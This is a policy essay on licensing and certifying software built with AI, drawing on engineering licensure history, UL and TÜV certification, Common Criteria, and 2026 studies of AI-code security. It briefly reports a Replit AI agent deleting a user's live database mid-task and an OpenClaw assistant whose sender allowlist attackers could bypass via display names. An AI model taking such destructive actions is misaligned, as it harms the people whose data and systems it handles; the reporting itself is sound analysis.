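In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. In 1999, the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, declared that licensing was premature and would do little to make software more reliable. The ACM argued that the field did not yet have a settled body of knowledge for a board to test, so a licence would falsely reassure the public.

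NSPE, two bodies from the electrical engineers' institute IEEE and the Texas board still formed a consortium to create a proper exam. They argued that software for emergency dispatch, information security and power grids affects the public as much as bridges do. NCEES agreed to develop the exam after ten state boards wrote in support, and first offered it in 2013.

NCEES counted only 81 candidates for the software engineering PE exam across its first five yearly sittings. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It held the last software exam in April 2019.

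Candidates for the software exam first had to pass the general engineering exam, and IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. The lack of regulation was probably a more serious problem. Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, said it was hard to get people to sit one when the boards weren't regulating the profession. A civil engineer needs a licence to submit plans to a city, but a programmer at a software company could do the same job without passing the exam, and in most states with the same title. The small turnout is therefore weak evidence of whether an exam can pick out good software engineers, but it does suggest that few will take one unless somebody demands the result.

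### Proposals to license programmers

Calls to license software engineers return when software causes visible harm. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes in which software was suspected, MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Should We Do to Prevent Software From Failing?* called for a licence to write critical software. It compared such systems to skyscrapers, which need licensed architects and engineers.

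The fullest recent proposal, Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), would require engineers who build AI systems to have a degree from an accredited university and a licence. Independent bodies of engineers would write the rules of conduct and update them as the technology changed, which Sharma thinks legislators are too slow to do. Boards could suspend engineers who broke the rules or revoke their licences, and people harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice, as patients can sue doctors.

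Sharma's strongest argument is that licensing could give engineers more power inside companies. An unlicensed engineer who objects to releasing an unsafe product can appeal only to the employer's goodwill. A licensed engineer could answer that approving it would breach professional standards and expose the company to lawsuits. The objection that AI has no settled standards echoes one the ACM made in 1999. Sharma replies that medicine and law also began with crude minimum rules and refined them over time.

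In his short post *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier found licensing appealing but doubted that it was feasible. One reader asked how anyone could enforce a licence when people can build a model anywhere and share it online. Another predicted that licensing would create a closed shop and raise prices.

Sharma's licence would also not cover the people in the three cases. It would apply to people who build AI, and the clinic owner only uses it. Even if every engineer who built the model she prompts had a licence, the model could still write a booking system that shows one clinic's patients to another.

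In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (September 2026), Pete Warden, a software engineer who used to work at Apple, argues for rules but against licensing everyone who programs. He gives several reasons why gatekeeping "just won't work". The United States has about 2 million software engineers, many of them self-taught, compared with about 200,000 civil engineers. Software written in one country can run in any other, and its design keeps changing after release. At many companies an executive can overrule an engineer's safety objection and hire a replacement if the engineer resigns. Many projects have no clear owner.

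AI makes the argument about numbers much stronger, because someone who creates an app by describing it to an AI in plain words does not appear in any count of software engineers. A licence to write software would now have to cover the adult who made the chore rota in case (a), which would be absurd.

Warden would start with a voluntary accreditation, perhaps through the ACM, that engineers could show to employers. This resembles a California title act without legal force. Voluntary schemes in engineering have a poor record. The 81 software candidates are one example. Another is the continuing-education programme that the Texas board ran from 1995, in which only about a tenth of its engineers took part. Warden partly answers this by suggesting that large buyers, especially governments, could insist on quality standards. That would give engineers a reason to seek accreditation, but it would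 not affect software that nobody buys, such as the insulin app.

Warden also wants every project to have a single owner, usually the lead engineer, who can veto decisions that affect safety. Apple already names a "directly responsible individual" for every task. Warden admits that executives could still sack an owner who used the veto, but thinks a written objection that cites a recognised code of ethics would help anyone who later sued the company. A licence would protect the owner better. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature, a company that sacked the owner would have to find another licensed engineer to sign, who would risk the same penalty.

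### Reserving the signature

Most objections to licensing programmers are to controlling who writes software, but engineering boards don't control who draws up designs. The Wyoming Legislature's *Practice of Professional Engineering and Professional Land Surveying* lets unlicensed staff do the work if a licensee has responsible charge of all the final designs that the firm files with the state. It even lets people do some of the work without a licence on land they own or lease.

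If software were licensed this way, anyone could write any program, with or without AI, but certain programs could not go into use until a qualified person had signed them. The number of signers could be small, and it would not matter how or in which country the maker had learned to program. An engineer could use an AI model much as engineers have always used drafters. NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying, so the boards already expect their members to work with it. But an engineer who needs full knowledge of the work before signing could not vibe-code it. They would have to understand the program well enough to explain it, which is close to the test Willison proposes for professional work.

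A signature is useful only if somebody rejects unsigned work. Johnston could insist on competent maps because people who wanted water had to file them at the state engineer's office. The software exam failed largely because programs did not have to be filed with any such office.

The insulin app in case (c) is a hard test. Suppose the parent may write and use the app for their own child, but needs a licensed engineer's signature before sharing it. The engineer would ask where the maximum dose came from and learn that the parent had chosen it for an eight-year-old. Landwehr's machine-checkable rules could not have revealed that. If the engineer knew little about insulin, the rule on competence would require help from a diabetes specialist. They might insist that each family's doctor set the limit, and the engineer might refuse to sign until the parent changed the app.

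The signature would cover only the version that the engineer had examined. A digital signature can enforce this because a computer calculates it from the exact contents of a file, so changing a single character makes the check fail. If a family's AI tool rewrote the dosing calculation, the family could see that the app was no longer signed.

The licence would not stop families from installing an unsigned app. That would again be up to the pump's manufacturer, which could make its pumps accept commands only from signed versions. Older pumps might not be able to check for a signature, and some families would keep using the unsigned app with those.

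Somebody would also have to pay the engineer, who did not supervise the writing of the app and would have to study all of it, perhaps for weeks. The parent gives the app away, so if no charity or manufacturer covered the cost, the parent might not share it at all. Three hundred families would then avoid a dangerous dose limit, but they would also lose an app that had kept one child's blood sugar steadier than ever before.

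## Product certification: a laboratory that tests and marks

In product certification, a laboratory tests a few samples of a product, often until they break, and the manufacturer may then put the laboratory's mark on the rest. An engineer who signs the drawings for a bridge has to study that bridge, but paying an engineer to study every toaster would cost too much. The buyers of a million toasters share the cost of the laboratory's tests. In the United States, product certification grew out of insurers' losses from electrical fires.

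### Insurers and electric light

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* counts at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. These are probably the same fires mentioned in *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), which reports that a group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co blamed arc lamps, a rival technology, whose fires it said had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people".

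Edison's letter was a self-declaration, and the insurers had little means of checking it. They began writing rules for installers instead, and by 1896 the country had five incompatible electrical codes. That March, 23 people from insurers, manufacturers and other groups met in New York to merge them into what became the *National Electrical Code*. In the minutes, one speaker warned against copying London, where strict rules had stifled the business, and pointed out that there would be no premiums if nobody put in electric wiring. Insurers wanted fewer fires, but they also needed mills to insure, so they had good reason to want rules that people could afford to follow.

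Wiring rules could not show whether a particular switch or lamp was safe. William Merrill, an electrical inspector for Boston's insurers, proposed testing equipment before it went on sale, but his employers turned him down. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, the Palace of Electricity had untried wiring close to a façade of jute and plaster. According to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019), the fair's insurers considered refusing coverage, then brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring and issued the policies partly because of his work. Equipment makers he met there began asking how they could confirm that their products were safe.

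In 1894 Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* lists his resources as two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' associations. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

The laboratory first tested an asbestos paper that its manufacturer described as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but absorbed moisture and was useless as an electrical insulator. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, a danger that a fire laboratory had no reason to look for.

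The insurers' national board helped fund UL until 1917, when the two separated their finances. By then the board was worried about being drawn into lawsuits from manufacturers. UL now depended on fees from those manufacturers, who wanted their products to pass, whereas the insurers had wanted to avoid paying for fires. To guard against this pressure, UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and councils of outside experts reviewed its engineers' findings before a product could carry the label. Around 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half of the products passed. A laboratory that failed half the products it tested was plainly not selling passes, though these figures come from UL's own admiring history.

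### The German boiler associations

In Germany, boiler owners set up the inspection bodies themselves. In January 1865 a boiler with a cracked hull exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but according to the website Meile der Innovationen, the more liberal state of Baden, which included Mannheim, had no inspections.

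A year later, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded a society to inspect and insure boilers. According to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*, they copied the Manchester Steam Users Association in England, and boiler operators and shipping companies in Hamburg did the same in 1869. In 1872, boiler owners in Elberfeld and Barmen, now part of Wuppertal, founded an association whose engineers checked members' boilers. It grew into the testing company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV is short for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association, and several companies still use the name.

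Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* credits the Mannheim society's success with persuading the state to give up its own inspections. Although the boiler owners were paying for checks on themselves, their society also insured the boilers, so it had good reason to be thorough, as Hartford Steam Boiler did in the United States. It also helped that the society's engineers examined every boiler. UL's engineers saw only samples, so they needed another way to assess the products they didn't see.

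### From a sample to a mark

UL's procedure today has five steps:

1. A standards body publishes a standard, which sets out what the product must withstand and how to test it. UL's standards arm, UL Standards & Engagement, has published more than 500 on electrical safety.
2. The manufacturer sends samples to the laboratory for a type test, which is a test whose result stands for every unit of the same design. Testers include misuse as well as normal use. In the 1920s UL's engineers worked a batch of switches six thousand times and dropped red-hot safes onto bricks from the height of a third storey.
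3. If the samples pass, the manufacturer gets permission to use the mark. Under its contract terms, UL Solutions (2024), the company that now does UL's testing, treats the use of the mark as agreement to factory inspections and their fees.
4. Inspectors visit the factory, normally without warning, at a frequency that depends on the product, as UL Solutions (2023) explains. They pick units at random from the production line and compare them with the design that passed. They also check the maker's test records and whether its instruments are properly calibrated, according to UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023).
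5. If a unit differs from the approved design, the inspector issues a variation notice, and a manufacturer that does not put the fault right can lose the mark.

The factory visits matter as much as the test. In the early 1920s, a manufacturer with twelve plants under UL inspection thought the visits were unnecessary because its own rules were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors found that several plants were ignoring those rules and that none of the company's own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Testing good samples would not have revealed these problems, which took three years to fix.

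At that time, UL also forbade manufacturers to change an approved device, even to improve it, without consulting UL first. This was a small burden on a company that made the same fuse for ten years.

### Why manufacturers want the mark

Certification was voluntary, so it depended on other people demanding the mark, and insurers were the first to do so. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mill owners to require in every electrical contract that the work follow the *National Electrical Code* and that all fittings come from the insurers' approved list. By the 1920s, insurers also gave large discounts to buildings with approved sprinklers.

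Dealers soon learned that the UL mark raised the price of a product. At an auction in Brooklyn in 1922, a box of electrical receptacles sold for ten dollars a hundred after the auctioneer said they were approved. When the buyer discovered that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to put the box up again, and the best offer was four dollars a hundred.

The law made the mark much harder to do without. A UL standard is voluntary until a building, electrical or fire code refers to it, and then an inspector can reject equipment that does not comply. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also requires laboratory approval for many kinds of workplace equipment, including most electrical goods. It recognises the laboratories that may give approval and lists the standards each may use, which is a form of accreditation. UL is now one of several competing laboratories. *Underwriters Laboratories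 Inc*, a company history, reports that more than 14 billion UL marks went onto new products in 1998.

Insurers and inspectors don't demand certification for most AI-built software, such as the family's chore rota. The clinic system in case (b) is closer to a fuse box, because the clinics that subscribe to it have insurers, who could refuse to cover a leak of patient records from uncertified software.

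### Common Criteria, the version for software

For more than twenty years, governments have run Common Criteria, a system for certifying the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in identity cards. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate. US agencies must buy certified products for national security systems.

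The evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the maker lists the product's security claims and draws a boundary around the parts to be examined. The evaluators test only those claims. One network camera earned a certificate on the assumption that nobody could connect a hostile device to its local network, so the evaluators probably never tested its network connection, where most attackers would start. Makers may draw the boundary narrowly on purpose.

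Traditionally, each certificate also carried an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. The level measures how thoroughly evaluators examined the product's claims, so a product with weak claims can score highly. At level 1, evaluators mostly test the product's external behavior. Level 4 adds a review of its design and some of its program code, and level 7 requires mathematical proofs about the design. A version of Windows reached level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Few offices meet that assumption, and the internet does not. The US scheme has since dropped levels. It now tests all products of one kind against the same published list of requirements, so buyers can compare two firewalls but cannot pay for a more thorough evaluation of either.

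The maker chooses the laboratory and pays it. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how these evaluations go wrong, reports that an evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Patel, who carried out evaluations at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes the work as mostly making bad things happen, such as sending a device a forged certificate to see whether the device refuses it. These tests catch real faults, such as a device that offers only nine of the twelve encryption methods its maker claims.

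The search for unknown flaws is weaker. In the type of evaluation Patel describes, the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities that are already public, then tries attacks that someone with little time and ordinary equipment could carry out. Evaluators have no procedure for finding a flaw that nobody has thought of, so the result depends on their skill, their curiosity and how much time is left. Researchers once defeated a certified PIN pad by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside.

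### What happens when a certified product is patched

Each certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the maker issues a security patch, customers must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a vulnerability that attackers now know about. A quicker procedure lets makers extend a certificate to cover minor changes, but Patel notes that attackers still move faster than the procedure does.

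In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) read 25 of these extensions for products in which flaws had become known since certification. One dealt with a flaw by updating the manual to keep the vulnerable feature switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several declared the flaws outside the boundary and gave their reasons in a non-public report.

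### How many certified products had flaws

The same study is the best evidence on whether certificates mean much. It collected all 5,356 Common Criteria certificates on the scheme's website, 1,631 of them still active. It then searched the US government's National Vulnerability Database for flaws in each product, matching them by name and version number. A manual check of 100 certificates found that 89% of the matches were correct.

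About 7% of the products (362) had at least one known vulnerability, and together those products had 3,114. The true share must be higher, since the program could match only 684 certificates to any entry in the database. Makers of smart cards, for instance, rarely report flaws there. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public when the product was certified, though some of those products may have contained a fix that their version number did not show.

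The study also tested whether stricter evaluation goes with fewer flaws, using a rank correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. The correlation between the assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Between the level and the vulnerabilities' average severity, it was −0.28. Several individual requirements, including vulnerability assessment and careful version tracking, had slightly stronger correlations, up to −0.35.

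Products with higher levels had about as many known flaws as the others, but their flaws were somewhat less serious. Janovsky and colleagues call this relationship strong, which overstates a correlation of that size. It also doesn't show that evaluation made the flaws less serious, because makers who pay for a high level may be more careful to begin with. The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it cannot show how many flaws certification prevented. It found that certified products suffer from much the same kinds of mistake as open-source projects. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Landwehr's draft building code would rule out most of these at far less cost than an evaluation.

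### Why a type test suits toasters better than generated programs

In one respect, software should suit a type test better than toasters do. Inspectors visit toaster factories because someone there might use thinner wire to save money, but copies of a program are identical, and a digital signature can prove that a copy matches the version the laboratory tested. If a company sells the same program to a million people, one careful evaluation could serve them all.

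AI-built software often has few users, and its makers change it constantly. The table shows how this affects the cost. For comparison, it assumes that every evaluation costs $240,000, which is typical for Common Criteria and far more than evaluating a toaster costs.

| | Toaster | Clinic system, case (b) | Insulin app, case (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares the cost | A million buyers | Twelve clinics | Three hundred families |
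| Cost to each | 24 cents | $20,000 | $800 |
| Changes after the test | A new model every few years | Most weeks | Whenever a family's AI tool rewrites it |

A cheaper evaluation would not solve the problem of frequent changes. If evaluating the clinic system took six months, the owner would change it about twenty times before the certificate arrived. The clinics could not stay on the certified version, because they all use the single live copy that she keeps changing. Patel sees the same problem in online services generally, and considers it an open question how to certify a product that never stops changing. UL's old rule against unapproved changes would solve the problem only if the owner asked permission every week.

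The chore rota in case (a) has no type to test. Two households that make the same request to the same AI tool will get different programs, and one may have a flaw that the other lacks. Certifying the tool as if it were a factory would not solve this problem, because a factory inspector checks that today's product matches the approved one, and the tool makes something different each time.

Another problem for the insulin app is that a Common Criteria evaluation tests security claims. It might confirm that only the family's own phone can send commands to the pump. But the evaluators would have no reason to question the maximum dose, because the parent never thought of it as a danger and so would not have listed it among the claims. A standard for insulin software could require a safe limit for each patient, much as UL's standards describe the misuse a kettle must survive, but somebody would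 have to write it first.

Type testing can still work for the parts of AI-built software that are the same everywhere. The insulin pump is mass-produced, so a laboratory could test once, for every family, whether it refuses a dose above the doctor's limit. A hosting company could put one tested login system, unchanged, into every app it runs. Manufacturers already use tested components in electrical goods, and UL's inspectors look at the components inside a product as well as the finished product, according to UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services*.

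A flaw in a shared part also affects the products that use it. In 2017 researchers revealed that a software library in security chips made by Infineon, a German company, generated encryption keys that an attacker could break. Laboratories had certified the chips at high levels. Janovsky and colleagues traced the library to 16 certificates and found another 119 that referred to those. Estonia's national identity cards also used the library, but in a different chip. A warning sent to EU governments in June named other products. Estonia's government learned of the danger to its cards only in September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. Anyone who certifies shared parts for AI-built software will therefore need a list of the apps that contain them. A hosting company could produce one in minutes for the apps it runs, but nobody could do so for the insulin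 app.

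## Deciding whether the use of AI should itself trigger a check

A certification scheme for software could look only at what each program does. Laboratories test toasters the same way whether a person or a robot assembled them, and building officials ask what a building is for, whatever tools the builder used. Alternatively, the scheme could have an AI trigger, a rule that software needs a check because an AI wrote it. That rule would be easy to state, and it would cover the chore rota, the clinic system and the insulin app alike. It makes sense only if AI-written programs are more dangerous than human-written programs that do the same job.

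### Security tests of AI-written programs

Most of the measurements concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. One long-running series comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding them. Its July 2026 report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer*, reported that AI models had passed its security tests on 56% of tasks, almost the same as a year earlier, and had written code with a known vulnerability on the rest. The latest round gave eleven new models 80 tasks, with instructions that didn't mention security. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, while six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%.

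Pass rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of flaw. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. They passed only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's submitted text runs as code in another visitor's browser.

Veracode tested models on tasks "where security is needed", in the words of its co-founder Chris Wysopal, so the 44% is not the share of all AI-written software that is vulnerable. Veracode also tested the models on their own, whereas many programmers now use coding agents, which can read a project's files, run the program and correct their own mistakes.

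Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested agents built on six leading models. They took 150 known vulnerabilities from real software, deleted the code that contained each one, and had the agent rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, with the deleted code ranging from one function to a whole section of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

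The agents' programs worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks. But even the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote a program that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25%. In one task, an agent using Kimi K3 wrote a feature for importing files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug with damaged archives and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But the feature let anyone who uploaded a file make the server create whatever program objects the file named, which is a well-known route for attacks. A maker would not have noticed this by trying out the feature.

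Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25% to 46%. The remaining failures were mostly of particular kinds. Without the reminder, agents avoided memory errors in about a third of attempts but avoided leaking information in fewer than one in a hundred. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents handle dangers visible in the code they are writing but miss unstated rules, such as who may see which data. The clinic system in case (b) depends on such a rule, because each clinic must see only its own patients.

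These scores exaggerate the danger of an ordinary program because the researchers chose places where the original developers had made mistakes. The original programs would score zero on the same tasks.

### Comparisons with human-written programs

Three studies from 2026 compare AI-written and human-written programs directly.

- Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, used 851 programming-contest tasks. They compared 7,223 C++ programs by three models that anyone can download with 1,695 programs by human contestants, running them with tools that report memory and arithmetic errors.
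- Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 human-written functions, which are small units of a program, from open-source projects. They had AI models write each function again from its description, then scanned both versions for patterns associated with vulnerabilities.
- Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched public projects for program code whose comments credited an AI tool. They matched it with human-written code of similar length, taken from the same project before AI use began there.

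| Study | What it measured | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | C++ programs with an error when run on test data | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| Improta and colleagues, OpenAI models | Python functions with a security warning | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| | Java functions with a security warning | 8.2% | 3.0% |
| | C functions with a security warning | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mao and colleagues | Warnings of all kinds per 1,000 lines | 10.0 | 13.6 |
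| | High-risk warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The contest study shows the widest gap. After adjustment for a program's length and how many tests it passed, the odds of an error were 2.15 times as high for the AI programs as for the human ones (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). But the contest had already accepted the human programs, whereas the AI programs were first attempts by models much weaker than those of late 2026. The result also depends partly on the method of checking. Another tool searches mathematically for inputs that would break a program, and among the programs it could analyse, it flagged the human ones somewhat more often.

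Improta and colleagues found that the gap between AI and human code depends on the programming language. AI did worse in Python and Java. In C, human-written code had more than twice as many serious warnings as code from OpenAI's model, mostly for buffer overflows. The AI functions were about half as long, probably because the models left out error handling and unusual cases. The models in the main comparison were old, but code from a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, still drew security warnings on about a third of 600 especially difficult tasks.

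The third study is closest to normal working conditions, and it found no overall penalty for AI-written code. Mao and colleagues suggest that programmers had reviewed and adapted the AI's work before adding it to their projects. Programmers who credit an AI in a comment may also be more careful than most. The AI-written parts needed more follow-up changes over the next 90 days, though a few cases accounted for most of those changes.

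Together, the studies suggest that AI-written programs carry more risk when nobody reviews them, at least in common web languages, and that much of the extra risk disappears when a competent person works on them. They don't prove it, because none compared reviewed and unreviewed versions of the same program.

### Flaws and incidents in released software

In February 2026, a security lapse exposed data at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports in *Cyber* (2026) that Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had relied on AI to write the whole site.

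A different kind of failure happened in 2025 at Replit, another service for building apps with AI. Its AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them* covers the incident. A check of the finished software could not have prevented this, because the AI did the damage while it was working. Limits on what the AI could delete and a backup out of its reach would have been more useful.

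Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count such flaws systematically. Their tool, the Vibe Security Radar, starts from public security advisories, finds the lines that caused each vulnerability and searches the project's history for the signature of an AI tool, such as a tag naming it as co-author. By 20 March 2026 it had confirmed 74 cases, of which Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classes 14 as critical and 25 as high risk. There were 35 cases in March, up from 6 in January and 15 in February. By 24 March, the count on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had reached 78.

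One of the listed flaws was in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can take instructions through chat services. It was supposed to obey only senders on an approved list, but in one chat service it compared the list with display names, which users can change. An attacker could therefore pass the check by using an approved sender's ID as their display name. The flaw broke the kind of unstated rule that Wu's agents missed. Normal use would not have revealed it, because the assistant worked correctly for approved users.

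The 74 cases came from 43,849 advisories, or about one in 600. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, calls the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. For example, OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely vibe-coded, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI are gone from its history. The monthly rise is also hard to interpret because people were using AI tools more. Nobody can turn the count into a failure rate without knowing how much AI-written software there is.

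### Problems with an AI trigger

Human-written software is not a safe standard either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that defects per line have stayed broadly the same over time, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described hand-written software as "consistently vulnerable".

AI also repeats human mistakes. Wu and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts and found that some models had reproduced the original flawed program from memory. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average when that code was insecure. The newest models tested, Claude Opus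 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also copied flaws. A trigger that exempted human-written software would leave the original flaws unchecked.

A second problem is that nobody can reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a program. Raw AI output does have a recognisable style. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions resembled one another more than they resembled human work, and the Georgia Tech team is building a detector based on naming, function organisation and error handling. But Mao and colleagues measured 77 properties of code in real projects and found mostly tiny differences between AI and human work. A detector would therefore struggle with code that a person had edited, and makers could try to evade it by asking the AI to change its style. It would also flag some code written entirely by people.

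Labels are easier to read than style but also easy to remove. Mao's team could study AI-written code only where programmers had chosen to mention the AI in a comment. Even then, when the team hand-checked samples of the files it had classed as containing AI work, 12 to 15% contained none.

Most new software has both human and AI authors. Sun and colleagues cite Google's report that agents write 75% of its new code and a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of the new code in organisations that have adopted it. A check triggered by any use of AI would therefore cover nearly all new professional software.

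Setting a threshold, such as AI having written half of all lines, would not solve this. The most dangerous part of the insulin app in case (c) is a single number, the maximum dose. A programmer could rewrite the app's menus and charts by hand until most lines were human-written, and the app would no longer trigger the check even though its dose calculation was unchanged.

An AI trigger would also penalize makers who disclose their use of AI. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases on Georgia Tech's radar, partly, according to Zhao, because they leave the clearest signatures, so tools that leave no trace look safer than they are. If makers also had to pay for an evaluation whenever their code carried a signature, they would have a strong reason to delete it, and researchers would lose one of their few ways to study flaws introduced by AI.

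### What the Canadian and British agencies advise

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's October 2026 guidance for organisations that use vibe coding bases oversight on the program's risk, which is higher if, for example, the program holds personal information or supports critical infrastructure. Under this approach, the clinic system would need close review because it holds sensitive records, and a similar system that a programmer wrote by hand would hold the same records.

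The guidance also makes the user responsible for directing the AI and checking its work, and warns that producing secure software still takes technical expertise. It suggests asking the AI neutral questions to avoid sycophantic answers, so the clinic owner should ask how one clinic could access another's records rather than whether the records are safe.

The guidance is advice to organisations, so it would not cover the parent in case (c), who built the insulin app at home. The principle would still apply, and an app that can kill a child would need much more scrutiny than a prototype.

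The NCSC took a more severe view of AI-written software in *Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)*, a post of 24 March 2026. SaaS (software as a service) is software that customers use online by subscription, as the twelve clinics do. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Dave Chismon, who wrote the post and is the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, thought AI-generated code currently posed intolerable risks for many organisations. He also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm" in which experienced developers could become much more productive.

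SC Magazine UK summarises the "commandments" that the post proposes:

- AI companies should train models to write secure program code by default.
- Users should have proof of where a model came from.
- AI should audit all program code.
- Deterministic guardrails, which are fixed limits that do not depend on an AI's judgement, should restrict what a program can do.

The first two are specific to AI, but the others would protect people from human mistakes as well. One such guardrail is a maximum dose set inside the insulin pump, which works regardless of who or what wrote the faulty instruction.

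### Asking who has read the program

Whether a program needs a check should therefore depend on the harm it can do, and AI use alone is a poor reason to require one. An AI trigger would cover the 1.2 million new projects created on Lovable each week, most of them probably as harmless as the chore rota. It would also miss an insulin app that a parent had written by hand, even if the app contained the same maximum dose.

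A narrower version of the trigger is worth keeping. When a program's potential harm brings it into the scheme, the certifier should ask every maker to name a competent person who has read the code and can explain it. This is close to Willison's test for professional work. A maker who cannot name anyone would have to supply stronger evidence of other kinds, such as more extensive testing.

A check triggered by a lack of review would target the likely source of the extra risk. It would also cover risks that an AI trigger would miss, such as a program copied from the internet or bought from a contractor who has since disappeared. Experienced engineers who use AI carefully would face no penalty for saying so.

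False answers would also be easier to catch. An examiner could choose part of the program and ask the named person what it does and what would happen if it failed. Someone might prepare by having an AI explain the program, but if they learned enough to answer well, the requirement would have served its purpose. The clinic owner could not pass such an interview today. She could hire a programmer to study the system, or pay for the additional tests.

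The main objection is that people may soon be unable to read most new software. Sun and colleagues already describe human review as largely infeasible because agents produce so much code. If they are right, even large companies will often be unable to name someone who has read the code, and the route that requires stronger evidence will become the usual one. AI review could supply some of that evidence. When Sun's team asked agents to check their own vulnerable programs for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, which is useful but far from sufficient for a program that doses insulin.

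Makers should also record which AI tools and models they used, even though using AI should not itself trigger a check. Zhao points out that models repeat their mistakes, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one AI-written program can search thousands of others for it. Certifiers could use the records to do the same search first. They will get honest records only if naming a model doesn't lead to higher fees or extra scrutiny for the maker.

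## Sorting hobby projects from safety-critical software

A certification scheme based on potential harm needs a way to measure harm and a policy on what to expect of hobbyists. A single scale from hobby projects to safety-critical software would not settle both, because "hobby" describes who made the software and why, while "safety-critical" describes what it can do to people. The insulin app in case (c), for example, would belong at both ends of the scale.

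| | Failure is a nuisance | Failure can kill or seriously injure |
|---|---|---|
| Made as a hobby | The chore rota, case (a) | The insulin app, case (c) |
| Made for sale | A restaurant's menu app | The software inside a commercial insulin pump |

The clinic system in case (b) is for sale, and its possible harm lies somewhere between the two columns.

Certification rules should consider both who made the software and how much harm it could cause. Rules based only on the maker would exempt an insulin app built by a parent, while rules based only on harm would hold that parent to the same requirements as a pump manufacturer. Some parents would then give up, and others would carry on without telling anyone. Several industries already have good scales for harm, and the aviation industry has long experience with hobbyists who build dangerous machines.

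### Aircraft software, levels A to E

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada mainly use a guidance document called DO-178C to approve aircraft software. Industry professionals wrote it with little government oversight, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry.

Before anyone looks at the program, engineers assess the aircraft system that the software belongs to and ask what would happen if it failed or misbehaved. The worst effect sets the software's level. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, the level comes from this assessment and not from the software itself. A huge program that plays films to passengers may therefore be level E, while a few hundred lines that help to steer the aircraft will be level A.

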